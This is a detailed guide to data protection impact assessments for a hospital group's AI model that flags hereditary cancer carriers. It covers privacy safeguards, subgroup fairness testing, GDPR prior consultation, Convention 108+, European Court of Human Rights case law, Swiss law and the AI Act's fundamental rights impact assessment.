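A hereditary cancer model is a hard case for differential privacy because carriers are rare and the method limits the influence of unusual records. Suppose a version trained with ε = 1 finds 185 of the 250 known carriers instead of 225. The group would miss 40 more carriers to protect patients against someone learning that they had been to the hospital. That is a poor trade-off while the model stays behind a hospital login, but it might be reasonable if the supplier wanted to publish the model file.

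### Synthetic data

A hospital or supplier can use synthetic records for staff training, product demonstrations and building software, so fewer people handle real patient data. The group's comparison of options showed that synthetic records are a poor substitute for the model's real training data.

Synthetic records are also not automatically anonymous. Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro compared several generators in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (2022) and found none that did well on both usefulness and privacy. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso reached a similar conclusion in *Synthetic Data* (2022) and added that it is hard to predict which patients a generator will expose. Patients with unusual records tend to be at greater risk. Before giving synthetic records to outsiders, the group should test them with the same kinds of attacks it would use on a model.

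### Testing by patient group

None of the safeguards so far helps a patient whom the model scores wrongly. To address that risk, the group needs to measure the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate separately for each patient subgroup, and correct the differences it finds.

The main difficulty is finding enough carriers. The group would need about 92 carriers of minority ancestry to estimate a sensitivity of 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points. It sees about 25 a year, and would have to genetically test all 2,500 minority-ancestry patients to identify them all. Testing the model with other hospitals that already know who their carriers are would be quicker.

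If the gap is real, the group can add training data or lower the cut-off for a high score. Suppose a lower cut-off for patients of minority ancestry raises sensitivity from 60 to 80 per cent and reduces specificity from 95 to 88 per cent. The model would find 20 of the 25 carriers instead of 15, but false alarms would rise from 124 to 297. That is about 35 more unnecessary tests for each extra carrier found, which many doctors would accept for a blood test. The group also needs legal advice on treating patients differently by ancestry, and some patients may object.

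A correction for disparities that works in one hospital may fail in another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues removed disparities from imaging models on the original data, but the models often did not stay fair elsewhere. The group should therefore repeat the tests at each of its three hospitals and after every retraining.

### Human review that can change the outcome

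A human reviewer needs the authority to change a result, and enough time and information to disagree with the model's output. The *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) of the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, put forward a draft resolution to give regulators a common understanding of "meaningful human oversight".

Explanations of the model's output may do little to help reviewers catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a study in which 457 American clinicians assessed written cases. They were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have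 been due to chance.

The group's planned reviews of 1,438 high scores would take about 240 hours a year at ten minutes each, and would spare some patients an unnecessary test. But they cannot find carriers who don't score high, and a tired doctor might wrongly dismiss a correct flag.

Changing the order of work would do more. The software could calculate the score only after the doctor has recorded whether to refer the patient, and then show the doctor only high scores. A low score could then no longer lead a doctor to decide against a referral at that appointment. Low scores might still affect later referrals if doctors come to assume that the system would have flagged anyone at risk.

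### The group's ratings with safeguards

The table repeats the group's eight initial ratings and adds the safeguards it could realistically introduce.

| Risk | Initial rating | Main safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low score leads a doctor to drop a referral | Very high | Referral decision first; low scores hidden | Very high, though perhaps one carrier a year instead of ten |
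| The model misses more carriers of minority ancestry | Very high | Testing by group; lower cut-off | Very high until tests show a smaller gap |
| A false alarm causes worry and a test | High | Fast genetic test; clear letter | High |
| Someone steals or leaks records | High | Secure environment; second login factor; no whole genomes unless proved necessary | Medium |
| An insurer or employer uses a result | Medium to high | Note in the file when a genetic test disproves a high score | Medium to high |
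| A relative learns of an unwanted risk | High | Genetic counselling before and after the test | High |
| A patient withholds information | High | Clear notice; opt-out from the supplier's reuse | High, because nobody knows the effect |
| Someone learns from the model that a person was a patient | Medium | Login; query limits; a flag instead of an exact score; attack tests | Low, if the model file stays in the hospitals |

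Only the leak and membership ratings fall. The group can argue that both events have become "unlikely" on its frequency scale, but it would still need evidence that the controls are in place. The harm from a stolen genome would be as severe as before.

In the first row, the safeguard spares nine patients out of ten but leaves the rating unchanged, because likelihood makes no difference in the last row of the EDPS matrix. The GDPR does not require a hospital to use that matrix. The group could reasonably choose one that reflects such an improvement, but it should do so before it rates anything. If it changes the matrix after seeing an unwelcome result, a regulator will suspect that it chose the new one to get the rating it wanted.

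The false alarm rating could drop to medium if patients get their test results within days and surveys show that the worry is brief. But the lower cut-off for minority-ancestry patients would add 173 false alarms a year.

### Prior consultation

If residual risk is high, Article 36 requires the controller to consult its supervisory authority before the processing starts. Regulators take this to mean a high risk that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost, and Recital 94 points to the same meaning. Article 36(1) could be read more broadly, to cover every project that needs a DPIA, because it refers to processing that would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the ...".

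The controller sends the authority the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, the division of responsibilities and the data protection officer's contact details. If the authority thinks the project would break the GDPR, for instance because the controller has underestimated a risk, it must give written advice within eight weeks. It can add six weeks for a complex project, but must tell the controller within a month of receiving the request. For a request that arrives on 1 February 2027, the deadline would be 29 March, or 10 May with the extension. The authority can pause these periods while it waits for more information.

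The authority can also use its ordinary powers, up to a ban on the processing. If it does not reply in time, the controller may start, but the lack of a reply does not count as approval, and the authority can still intervene later (recital 94). Under Article 36(5), a member state may require prior authorisation for processing carried out for tasks in the public interest, including public health.

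Prior consultations appear to be rare, although there seems to be no EU-wide count. One likely reason is that controllers rate their own residual risk, and a "medium" rating avoids a delay of up to 14 weeks and a regulator's attention. Italy was an exception because, until 2024, its law required researchers to consult the Garante before certain medical studies without patients' consent. Elsewhere, informal contact with regulators is probably more common than formal consultation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and issued recommendations in most cases.

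The hospital group should consult its authority, since six of its eight ratings are still wholly or partly high. Finding carriers whom nobody would otherwise have found is a strong argument for proportionality, but the duty to consult under Article 36 depends on how much risk remains, with no exception for useful projects. The authority may have little to add on clinical accuracy, which is closer to a medical device regulator's work, but it can still judge whether the group has a legal basis for the scoring and whether patients have been given a fair choice.

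While it waits, the group can build the software on synthetic records and prepare the genetics clinics, but it should not extract the 60,000 records. If the authority raises no objection, the group could start with the planned trial on 15,000 records. If the group cannot secure enough clinic appointments to test the flagged patients, it should abandon the project.

### Fines

As Rijo explains, failing to consult carries the same maximum fine as not doing a DPIA, 10 million euros or 2 per cent of turnover. A poor DPIA can also be fined up to that maximum. Actual fines range from 55,000 euros, which each Friuli health authority paid for several violations together, to eight-figure sums.

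Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has been unusually active, mostly over biometric data. It fined the national football league 1 million euros under Article 35 in December 2024 over biometric checks at stadiums, according to Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. In 2025 it fined the airport operator Aena 10,043,002 euros over facial recognition at boarding, according to BDO's *La AEPD en 2025*. Aena (2025) called the alleged breach formal and the fine disproportionate, and said it would go to court.

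A hospital may have more to fear from an order to stop using a model than from a fine. National law might exempt a public hospital from fines, but the hospital would still lose the money and time it had spent on the model if it received such an order.

### How to judge a finished assessment

The AEPD's decision on FC Barcelona (file EXP202305134) is useful because the club had a document it called a DPIA. In March 2023 the club asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their details online by scanning an identity document and taking a selfie, and software compared the two faces. The club's assessment rated 14 of 17 risks low and the other three negligible, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*.

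The authority found that the document listed an "image (photograph)" among the data but did not identify the facial biometrics. The document took face comparison as settled before assessing whether it was proportionate, although members could also verify their identity in person. Its low ratings did not reflect how sensitive the data were. The club argued that the AEPD's guidance at the time had treated such checks more leniently. This was a fair point about Article 9, and the authority dropped that charge, but the club still had a duty to assess a high risk. Iusport's *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona* notes that the case opened with a possible fine of up to 6 million euros; the final fine was 500,000 euros.

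The Irish regulator's experience points to a different weakness, which is poor transparency. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, 72 per cent of the decisions from its supervision staff involved transparency. The regulator told companies that explaining processing afterwards cannot make up for failing to explain it beforehand, and criticised notices that people would struggle to find. Some companies had held information back for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from evading detection. A hospital could hardly give that reason for a cancer model, since patients have no motive to deceive it. The Irish cases mostly concern large technology companies, so the percentage may not hold for hospitals.

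Someone reviewing a health AI assessment could start with these questions.

- Does it name the sensitive data? "Patient records" is too vague if the file contains whole genomes.
- Could the alternatives have won? Look for a test result or a cost, and for a date before the purchase contract.
- Can a reader trace each rating to a number or a stated judgement? A model that misses 50 carriers a year cannot have a "negligible" risk of error.
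- Which safeguards already work? A log that nobody reads is at best partly implemented.
- Where will patients see the notice, and when? For training data, the answer should be before the first extraction.
- What changed because of the assessment? Compare the first draft of the project with the final one.

The last question is often the most revealing. If the hospital group's assessment ends with the same 12,000 whole genomes, data fields and screen for doctors as the first proposal, either that proposal was unusually good or the group wrote the DPIA to justify it.

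### Do these assessments change anything?

Critics object that organisations assess their own projects. FC Barcelona did so, and regulators examined its ratings only after members complained. The usual reply is that the controller knows the system best and that no authority could read every assessment in advance, which is partly why the EU abandoned general notification. These reasons justify letting the controller write the assessment, but they are weaker arguments against an independent check of the riskiest ones. A hospital could ask another hospital's data protection officer to do that check.

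A related complaint is that assessments are kept secret. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish them, though the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines encourage publishing at least a summary. Hospitals can fairly withhold details that would help an attacker, and suppliers may have trade secrets, but neither reason justifies withholding the expected number of missed carriers.

Whether DPIAs stop bad projects is harder to establish, because abandoned projects usually leave no public record. One exception is in an AEPD file on a company that had been testing facial recognition since January 2023 for people using its recharge points. The company said it dropped the idea as unworkable after starting an impact assessment, which it never finished. Even there, the tests seem to have started before the assessment was complete. In 2020 the British government launched England's NHS Test and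 Trace programme for COVID-19 without any DPIA, and admitted this only after a campaign group threatened legal action.

More often, a good assessment changes a project without ending it. In 2021 a published Dutch DPIA found high risks in Google's software for schools and universities. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using it before the next school year if the risks remained, and Google agreed to change its terms that summer. But the Dutch institutions negotiated together, and a single hospital would have much less influence over a large supplier.

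Nobody has shown convincingly that organisations with better DPIAs harm fewer people. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya and colleagues, 2024) found 45 studies of how such assessments work in practice. Only four were quantitative, and many of the 28 qualitative studies it appraised had weak methods.

The hospital group could contribute some evidence by publishing its predicted numbers of false alarms and missed carriers before the model goes live. Patients' genetic tests would show within months whether the predicted number of false alarms was right. Checking the number of missed carriers would take years, and the group would have to deliberately look for carriers among patients with low scores.

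## Check the assessment against Convention 108+

Convention 108+ covers impact assessment in a single paragraph, so checking a finished DPIA against the treaty takes much less work than writing one. The protocol is not yet in force, but states that have ratified it should already have matching rules in national law. A few of its provisions, especially on explaining results to patients, go further than the GDPR.

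### What Article 10 requires

Article 10(2) requires states to impose two duties on controllers and, where applicable, processors. The first is to examine the likely impact of the processing on people's rights and fundamental freedoms before it begins. The second is to design the processing to prevent or minimise the risk of interference with those rights. A hospital that writes a thorough assessment but ignores an inexpensive safeguard it has identified meets only the first duty.

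The paragraph has no high-risk threshold, does not specify what the examination must contain and does not require anyone to consult the regulator. The explanatory report printed with the treaty in the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) adds some detail. The Committee of Ministers endorsed the report, which makes it part of the context for interpreting the treaty. Under the report, controllers can carry out the examination "without excessive formalities", but they must consider proportionality based on a comprehensive overview of the planned processing. Developers, security specialists, users and lawyers could help.

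In a passage about the powers of supervisory authorities, the explanatory report also advises controllers whose processing presents particular risks to consult the authority from the earliest stage of design. This advice is not binding, but a hospital that followed it would contact the regulator much sooner than Article 36 GDPR requires.

Article 10(4) lets states adapt these duties to the risk, taking into account the type and amount of data, the nature and purpose of the processing and, in some cases, the size of the organisation. The explanatory report gives the example of lighter rules for small businesses that process only non-sensitive customer data. States may even waive some of the duties for processing that poses no risk to anyone.

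Article 11 allows exceptions to listed provisions for purposes such as national security, but Article 10(2) is not on the list. The treaty's consultative committee adopted guidelines on Article 11 in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Convention 108* (2025). A defence ministry that built a model to predict illness in soldiers might fall outside the GDPR, which does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law. It would still have to examine the model's impact under Article 10(2) of the Convention, although the state could exempt it from proving to the supervisory authority that it had done so.

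### The two texts clause by clause

| | Convention 108+ | GDPR | What the hospital group should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any intended processing, though states may adapt the duty (Article 10) | Processing likely to result in a high risk (Article 35) | Small side projects that had no DPIA |
| Who must act | Controllers and, where applicable, processors | The controller, with the processor's help | Whether the supplier has examined its own part |
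| Content | Likely impact on rights, and a design that prevents or minimises interference | Description, necessity and proportionality, risks, measures | Whether the findings changed the design |
| Consultation | No duty, but the explanatory report recommends it for particular risks | Required if residual risk is high (Article 36) | Nothing more, if it consults under the GDPR |
| Sensitive data | Only with appropriate safeguards in law, notably against discrimination (Article 6) | Prohibited unless an exception applies (Article 9) | Which law contains the safeguards |
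| Automated decisions | No significant decision based solely on automated processing without considering the person's views, unless a law with safeguards authorises it (Article 9) | Allowed only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent, with stricter rules for health data (Article 22) | How a patient can challenge a score |
| Reasoning | On request, whenever the results are applied to the person (Article 9) | Information about the logic, at least for decisions under Article 22 (Articles 13 to 15) | Explanations for scores that a doctor has reviewed |
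| Transfers abroad | Mostly free between parties; elsewhere only with appropriate protection (Article 14) | Adequacy decision, safeguards or narrow exceptions (Chapter V) | Remote access by the American engineers |

The right to know the reasoning is the difference most likely to create work for a hospital. Under the GDPR, a hospital can argue that a doctor's review takes a score outside Article 22, and that it therefore doesn't owe the patient an explanation of the model's logic. It can't make that argument under Article 9(1)(c) of the Convention, which applies whether or not a person made the final decision. All 25,000 patients the group scores each year could ask for the reasoning, including the about 23,562 whom the model does not flag. In the explanatory report's example of credit scoring, an applicant should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no", as well as the answer itself.

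If 2 per cent of the patients asked for an explanation, the group would have 500 requests a year, or 125 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The group would save time if the software stored the main factors behind each score when calculating it. The stored factors would also help explain old scores after an update, when the group may no longer be able to run the earlier version. The explanatory report accepts that patients may exercise their rights over health data with the help of a health professional, so a nurse at the genetics clinic could give the explanation.

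Article 9(1)(a) gives people a chance to influence an automated decision. According to the explanatory report, they should be able to show that the data are inaccurate or that the profile does not fit their situation. An adopted patient, for instance, could point out that the model gave a low score because the record contains no family history. Unlike the GDPR, the Convention does not list consent as an exception to this right. The practical difference is small, because Article 22(3) GDPR also lets people who consented contest the decision.

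For sensitive data, the GDPR requires the controller to name an exception in the DPIA, such as medical care. Under Article 6 of the Convention, the controller should also identify the safeguards that national law provides. The explanatory report's examples include explicit consent, professional secrecy, encryption and measures that follow a risk analysis, so a DPIA can be one of the safeguards if the law requires it. The safeguards must be in law, so a hospital's voluntary promise is not enough. They must also address discrimination in particular. The group's model misses carriers of minority ancestry more often than other carriers, so this part of the DPIA needs more than a sentence about equal treatment.

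It is harder for a supplier to argue under the Convention that coded records are not personal data in its hands. *EDPS v SRB* left that argument open under EU law, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report treats pseudonymous data as personal data, partly because a code can single out one person from others. This is in some tension with another passage in the report, which does not regard people as identifiable if identifying them would take unreasonable time, effort or resources. A supplier could rely on that passage, but the argument would be weak for whole genomes.

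The two instruments also define genetic data slightly differently. The explanatory report limits them to characteristics that a person inherited or acquired during early prenatal development, whereas the GDPR's definition includes mutations that arise in a tumour later in life. A database of tumour mutations is still sensitive under the Convention because it reveals information about health. Both definitions cover the inherited variants that the group's model looks for.

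Convention 108+ requires data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive". According to the explanatory report, even adequate and relevant data are excessive if using them would interfere disproportionately with people's rights. Suppose the group proves that a model trained on 12,000 whole genomes finds two more carriers in 250 than one trained on the laboratory's yes-or-no labels. The genomes would then be relevant, but the group would still have to show that finding two more carriers justifies intruding on the privacy of 12,000 patients and their families.

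### Does a GDPR assessment satisfy the Convention?

A proper GDPR DPIA will almost always satisfy Article 10(2), because it covers everything the paragraph requires and more. The negotiators worked on the protocol alongside the EU's reform and, according to the explanatory report, took "utmost care" to keep the two consistent. An EU document on the protocol, reproduced by EU Monitor, lists the duty to examine likely impact among the modernised treaty's additional safeguards.

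It is harder to say whether the Convention requires an assessment where the GDPR does not. The lone doctor's transcription tool is a good test because recital 91 makes it debatable whether the tool needs a DPIA. Suppose the doctor's national authority agrees that it does not need one.

The Convention arguably still requires the doctor to examine the impact, because Article 10(2) applies to all intended processing and Article 11 permits no exception to it. The power in Article 10(4) to adapt this duty does not obviously relieve the doctor of it either. The explanatory report's examples are businesses with non-sensitive data and processing without any risk, and recordings of people describing their symptoms fit neither example.

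The opposite view relies on the same Article 10(4), which expressly mentions the volume of data and the size of the controller. Recital 91 adapts the duty on those grounds. The doctor also remains subject to other GDPR duties that apply below the high-risk threshold. Article 24 requires measures suited to the risks to people's rights, Article 25 requires data protection by design from the moment the controller chooses the means of processing, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. A controller can't comply with these duties without first considering the risks. Since the Convention allows an informal examination, doing so could satisfy it.

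The second view is more convincing as a defence of the GDPR, and an EU state probably does not breach the Convention by using a high-risk threshold. But the defence depends on doctors carrying out the lighter analysis. A doctor who installs the tool after only watching a sales video has not done that analysis, and has probably also breached Articles 24 and 25 GDPR.

A one-page assessment would be enough for this doctor. It should state where the recordings go, when the supplier deletes them, whether the supplier uses them to improve its product, and what happens if a patient does not want to be recorded. It should also cover mistakes in the notes. If the tool transcribes 8,000 consultations a year and one note in 400 contains a significant error that the doctor overlooks, 20 patients a year will have something wrong in their file, perhaps the wrong dose or a missing allergy. The doctor could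 reduce that number by checking medicines and allergies in every note before signing it.

### Guidance on genetic data and research

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2019) sets out how governments should regulate health-related data. It does not bind hospitals or states, but it is more specific than the treaty. Its duty to assess impact applies before processing starts and "at regular intervals", whether or not the risk is high. This strengthens the case for the lone doctor's single page, and for reviewing the hospital group's model every year even if nothing seems to have changed.

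The recommendation is most useful on genetics. Under it, researchers should weigh the risk to a patient's biological family when deciding whether they need genetic data. The GDPR covers relatives only indirectly, through its reference to "other persons concerned", so the group can cite the recommendation to justify including them in its risk table. Genetic data collected for prevention, diagnosis, treatment or research should be used only for those purposes or to help the people concerned make informed decisions about these matters. Insurers should not process existing predictive test results unless a law specifically provides for it.

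The recommendation also protects a patient's wish not to know something about their health, except in special circumstances. Before any analysis, patients should understand how the hospital will handle results, including unexpected findings. The hospital group has not yet dealt with this. Its 12,000 genomes may contain variants linked to Huntington's disease or inherited heart conditions, which are unrelated to the cancer model. The DPIA should state whether anyone will look for such variants and, if the laboratory could come across them anyway, who decides whether to tell the patient.

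For research, the recommendation requires consent by default but lets national law allow research without it, subject to safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data where they can. Where they cannot, the safeguards include having a trusted third party help code the data. The group could ask an independent body to hold the list linking codes to patients, so that neither the supplier nor the data scientists could open it. That body would have to be independent in practice. IQVIA's French databases had two intermediaries, but IQVIA had designed the whole chain.

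If a patient withdraws from a study, the researchers should destroy or anonymise the data without compromising the study's scientific validity. This rule is much harder to apply to a trained model than to a table of results, and the March 2019 recommendation does not explain what to do about weights that the patient's record has already influenced. The group's plan to leave withdrawn records out of the next annual version is a reasonable attempt, but it only partly follows the rule.

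### Guidance on AI

In January 2019, the treaty's committee adopted guidelines on AI, which are printed in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). They address developers, manufacturers and service providers directly. A company that sells software to hospitals without handling any patient data may have no DPIA duty under the GDPR, but under the guidelines it should still assess how its product could harm people's rights. The guidelines also call for governments to write that duty into public procurement, so a public hospital has a good argument for demanding an assessment in its tender.

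The guidelines warn about "de-contextualised" data and models, which are used without regard to the setting they came from. The hospital group's model is an example, because its known carriers all came from genetics clinics. Under the guidelines, developers should also offer feasible alternatives to AI. The group could let patients who decline a score fill in the family history questionnaire instead, as long as staff tell them it finds fewer carriers.

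The guidelines recommend that people whom a system may affect take an active part in assessing its risks, and that doctors remain free to disregard its suggestions. They also advise developers to consult the supervisory authority if an application could significantly affect people's rights, even if they have not shown that a high risk remains after safeguards. The guidelines are less helpful in extending the assessment to the functioning of democracy and to social and ethical values, because it is not clear what a hospital should write about democracy in a DPIA for a cancer model.

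The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, cover large language models and interpret Article 10(2) as requiring an assessment throughout a system's life, from training data to later changes in use. The draft separates risks in the model from risks in the system built around it. For the lone doctor's tool, a model-level risk would be that the model had memorised other patients' consultations, and a system-level risk would be that the software attached a transcript to the wrong patient's file. The doctor can test for misfiled transcripts in the practice, but can do little about memorisation except question the supplier.

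Under the draft, assessing the risks does not by itself entitle an organisation to process data. An assessment may lead to the conclusion that safeguards are not enough and that the processing should not begin, or should stop. The EDPB's template also allows for this outcome, but neither document specifies a level of harm at which a hospital must abandon a project.

The committee invited comments on the draft until 25 June, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reported in September that adoption was planned for the November plenary. Separate guidelines on neuroscience, which the committee scheduled for the same meeting, would concern hospitals that record brain signals, for example to control a prosthesis.

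### Health data at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights uses Convention 108 to interpret the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although it does not enforce the treaty. Article 8 already binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, so the Court's judgments on health data matter whether or not the protocol enters into force.

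In *Z v. Finland* (1997), the police were investigating a man for knowingly exposing women to HIV. They seized his wife's medical records and made her doctors testify. The Court accepted these measures because the crimes were serious. But it found that Finland had violated her rights because the case file would become public after only ten years, and because the appeal court's judgment revealed her name and her HIV infection. In describing the safeguards that national law must contain, the Court cited several articles of Convention 108, including the one on health data. It also warned that people who fear disclosure may avoid treatment, which supports the group's decision to treat the possibility of patients staying away as a serious risk.

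*I v. Finland* (2008) is closer to everyday hospital work. A nurse with HIV was a patient at the hospital where she worked, and came to suspect that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations of her file, listed by department rather than by person, and deleted even this once the file returned to the archive. The Finnish courts dismissed her claim because she could not prove that anyone had looked. The Strasbourg court, relying on the principles in *Z*, held that the state had failed to protect her, because the hospital's poor records had made proof impossible.

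A DPIA should therefore specify what the access log records and how long the hospital keeps it. If the group deleted its logs after 90 days, a patient who lost a job six months after receiving a high score could be in the same position as the nurse.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police could not use a blanket rule to keep the DNA samples and profiles of people who had not been convicted. It cited Convention 108 and took into account that advances in genetics might allow new uses of the samples. The same concern applies to a hospital that wants to keep whole genomes in case they become useful.

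In *Drelon v. France* (2022), a man who wanted to give blood refused to answer a question about his sex life, and the blood service recorded him under a code for men who have sex with men. The record was due to be kept until 2278. The Court found a violation, partly because the entry was based on speculation. A hospital could make a similar mistake if its software labelled a patient with a 14 per cent chance of carrying a BRCA mutation a "suspected BRCA carrier" and the label stayed in the file after a negative genetic test.

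None of these cases was decided on the basis of a missing impact assessment. This kind of protection also works slowly. The nurse became suspicious in the early 1990s and won her case in 2008.

### Parties outside Europe and GDPR adequacy decisions

Ratifying the protocol does not guarantee that a country's hospitals carry out impact assessments. Mauritius has a statutory duty much like the GDPR's, and Uruguay introduced one by decree in 2020. Argentina ratified in 2023, although its main data protection act, from 2000, does not expressly require impact assessments. In June 2026, the Council of Europe's committee heard about a new Argentine bill. A European hospital that plans a joint project with one in Buenos Aires should ask to see the assessment.

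Joining the treaty can help a country receive data from the EU. Under recital 105 GDPR, the European Commission should take accession to Convention 108 into account when it decides whether a country protects data adequately. An adequacy decision lets a hospital send data to that country without special contract terms. Switzerland, Argentina and Uruguay are parties and have adequacy decisions.

However, accession is neither sufficient nor necessary for an EU adequacy decision. Mauritius has ratified the protocol but has no adequacy decision, while Japan and New Zealand have decisions without being parties. Brazil and the EU announced mutual adequacy in January 2026, when Brazil was only an observer on the Convention 108 committee. The Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108* records that Brazil has since begun a preliminary check of its law against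 Convention 108+, and that Ecuador has committed to joining.

Article 14 of the Convention does not change this for EU hospitals. It generally stops parties from blocking transfers to one another on data protection grounds, but it has an exception for states bound by shared regional rules, which covers EU members according to the explanatory report. If a hospital in Mauritius wanted a copy of the group's model, the group would therefore still need a GDPR safeguard, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Using the Council of Europe's model clauses does not by itself satisfy the GDPR, although Uruguay's authority has approved them for all controllers in that country.

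Under the explanatory report, making data available to a recipient in another jurisdiction is a transfer, so remote access by the American engineers would count as one. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so Article 14 requires appropriate protection through US law or binding safeguards. The DPIA should identify which the group relies on.

### A Swiss hospital joins the project

Suppose a private hospital in Basel wants to join. It has the records of 8,000 patients, including 1,000 whole genomes, and would score 3,000 new patients a year. The group's own figures stay the same.

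Switzerland is outside the EU and ratified the protocol in September 2023, the month its revised Federal Act on Data Protection took effect. Article 22 of that act requires a DPIA if processing may lead to a high risk, and gives extensive processing of sensitive data as an example. Switzerland kept this high-risk threshold although Article 10(2) of the Convention has none, which suggests that governments outside the EU also consider this a permissible adaptation. Public hospitals mostly follow cantonal law, which can be stricter. Zurich's act, as amended in 2020, requires public bodies to assess the risks of any planned processing of personal data.

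The Basel hospital clearly needs a DPIA, and it can reuse most of the group's. Swiss law requires only a description of the planned processing, an assessment of the risks and the planned measures. The differences are mainly in the procedure surrounding the document.

| Question | The group's three hospitals | The Basel hospital |
|---|---|---|
| High risk remains after safeguards | Must consult the supervisory authority | Must consult the federal commissioner, unless it has consulted its own qualified data protection adviser |
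| Time for a reply | Eight weeks, plus up to six | Two months, plus up to one |
| Keeping the DPIA | No fixed period | At least two years after the processing ends |
| Coded genomes for research | Depends on national law | Normally the patient's consent and an ethics committee's approval |
| Penalty for having no DPIA | Fine on the organisation | No direct fine, but individuals who wilfully defy the commissioner's order risk up to 250,000 francs |

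The adviser exemption would let the Basel hospital skip consulting the federal commissioner even if its risk ratings were as high as the group's. This would save time, but it leaves the decision with someone the hospital pays. If the group's own authority gives written advice, the Basel adviser should at least read it before approving the same model.

The genomes are the main obstacle. Under the Swiss Human Research Act, the hospital generally needs a patient's consent to reuse coded genetic data for research and to send genetic data abroad for research. If 700 of the 1,000 patients have given suitable consent, the hospital has to leave out the other 300 genomes. Lawyers could also dispute whether building a commercial product counts as research.

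The extra data would probably add little. In the group's comparison, doubling the training data from 30,000 to 60,000 patients helped the model identify 15 more of the 250 known carriers. If every doubling brought the same gain, adding another 8,000 patients would help it identify two or three more, and the real gain is likely to be smaller because such improvements tend to level off. The Basel hospital would do better to start by using the model without contributing to its training. It could still send patients' records to the group's servers and receive the scores, since Switzerland and the EU each recognise the other's data protection as adequate.

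The hospital would still have to assess the scoring for its own patients. With the group's cautious error rates and the same share of carriers, the model would find 24 of 30 carriers a year, miss six and wrongly flag about 149 people. These rates may not hold in Basel, where records use different codes and some patients who live in France or Germany have part of their medical history there. The hospital should first test the model on past patients with known genetic results, if Swiss law permits that use.

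The insurance risk also needs a new rating. Swiss law lets insurers ask about existing predictive genetic test results when someone applies for life insurance above 400,000 francs. A high score leads to a test of this kind, so the Basel hospital should tell patients about this rule when it invites them, before they give a blood sample.

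## Combine it with the assessments other laws require

A hospital that has finished its DPIA may still need other assessments. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Medical device law requires evidence that a device is safe and works. From 2029, EU health data law will let organisations with a permit train models on other organisations' records. None of these replaces the DPIA. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from one provision on bias testing and one on supervised trials. The assessments use many of the same facts, so a hospital can save work by collecting them once.

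### What a FRIA contains

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, calls an organisation that uses an AI system its deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under Article 27, the deployer carries out the FRIA, which must cover:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
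- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must finish the FRIA before first using the system and update it when any of these points changes. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

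A good DPIA already contains most of this, though often not the complaints procedure. Unlike a DPIA, a FRIA under Article 27 does not require the deployer to show that it needs the system, name a legal basis or examine how the developer trained the model. If the hospital group had to do a FRIA, the assessment would cover the 25,000 patients scored each year but not the 60,000 whose records were used to train the model.

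Under Article 27(4), where the DPIA already meets one of the duties in Article 27, the deployer can refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. The current wording comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 and is separate from the pending bill that would amend the GDPR. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, must produce a template questionnaire that also lets deployers reuse their DPIAs this way. Reuse only helps if the DPIA covers harms beyond leaks and theft, such as wrong triage decisions.

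The AI Act prescribes no method for a FRIA. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one for researchers seeking EU funding, with questionnaires and a case study, though it is not official EU guidance. In one of its examples, a personalised medicine model that under-represents some groups may harm both the right to health and the right to non-discrimination. The hospital group has this problem with carriers of minority ancestry.

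Skipping a FRIA may carry a smaller fine than skipping a DPIA. The AI Act sets a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover for breaches of certain listed duties. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duty under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

### Which health systems need one

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 set out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The FRIA duty applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2).

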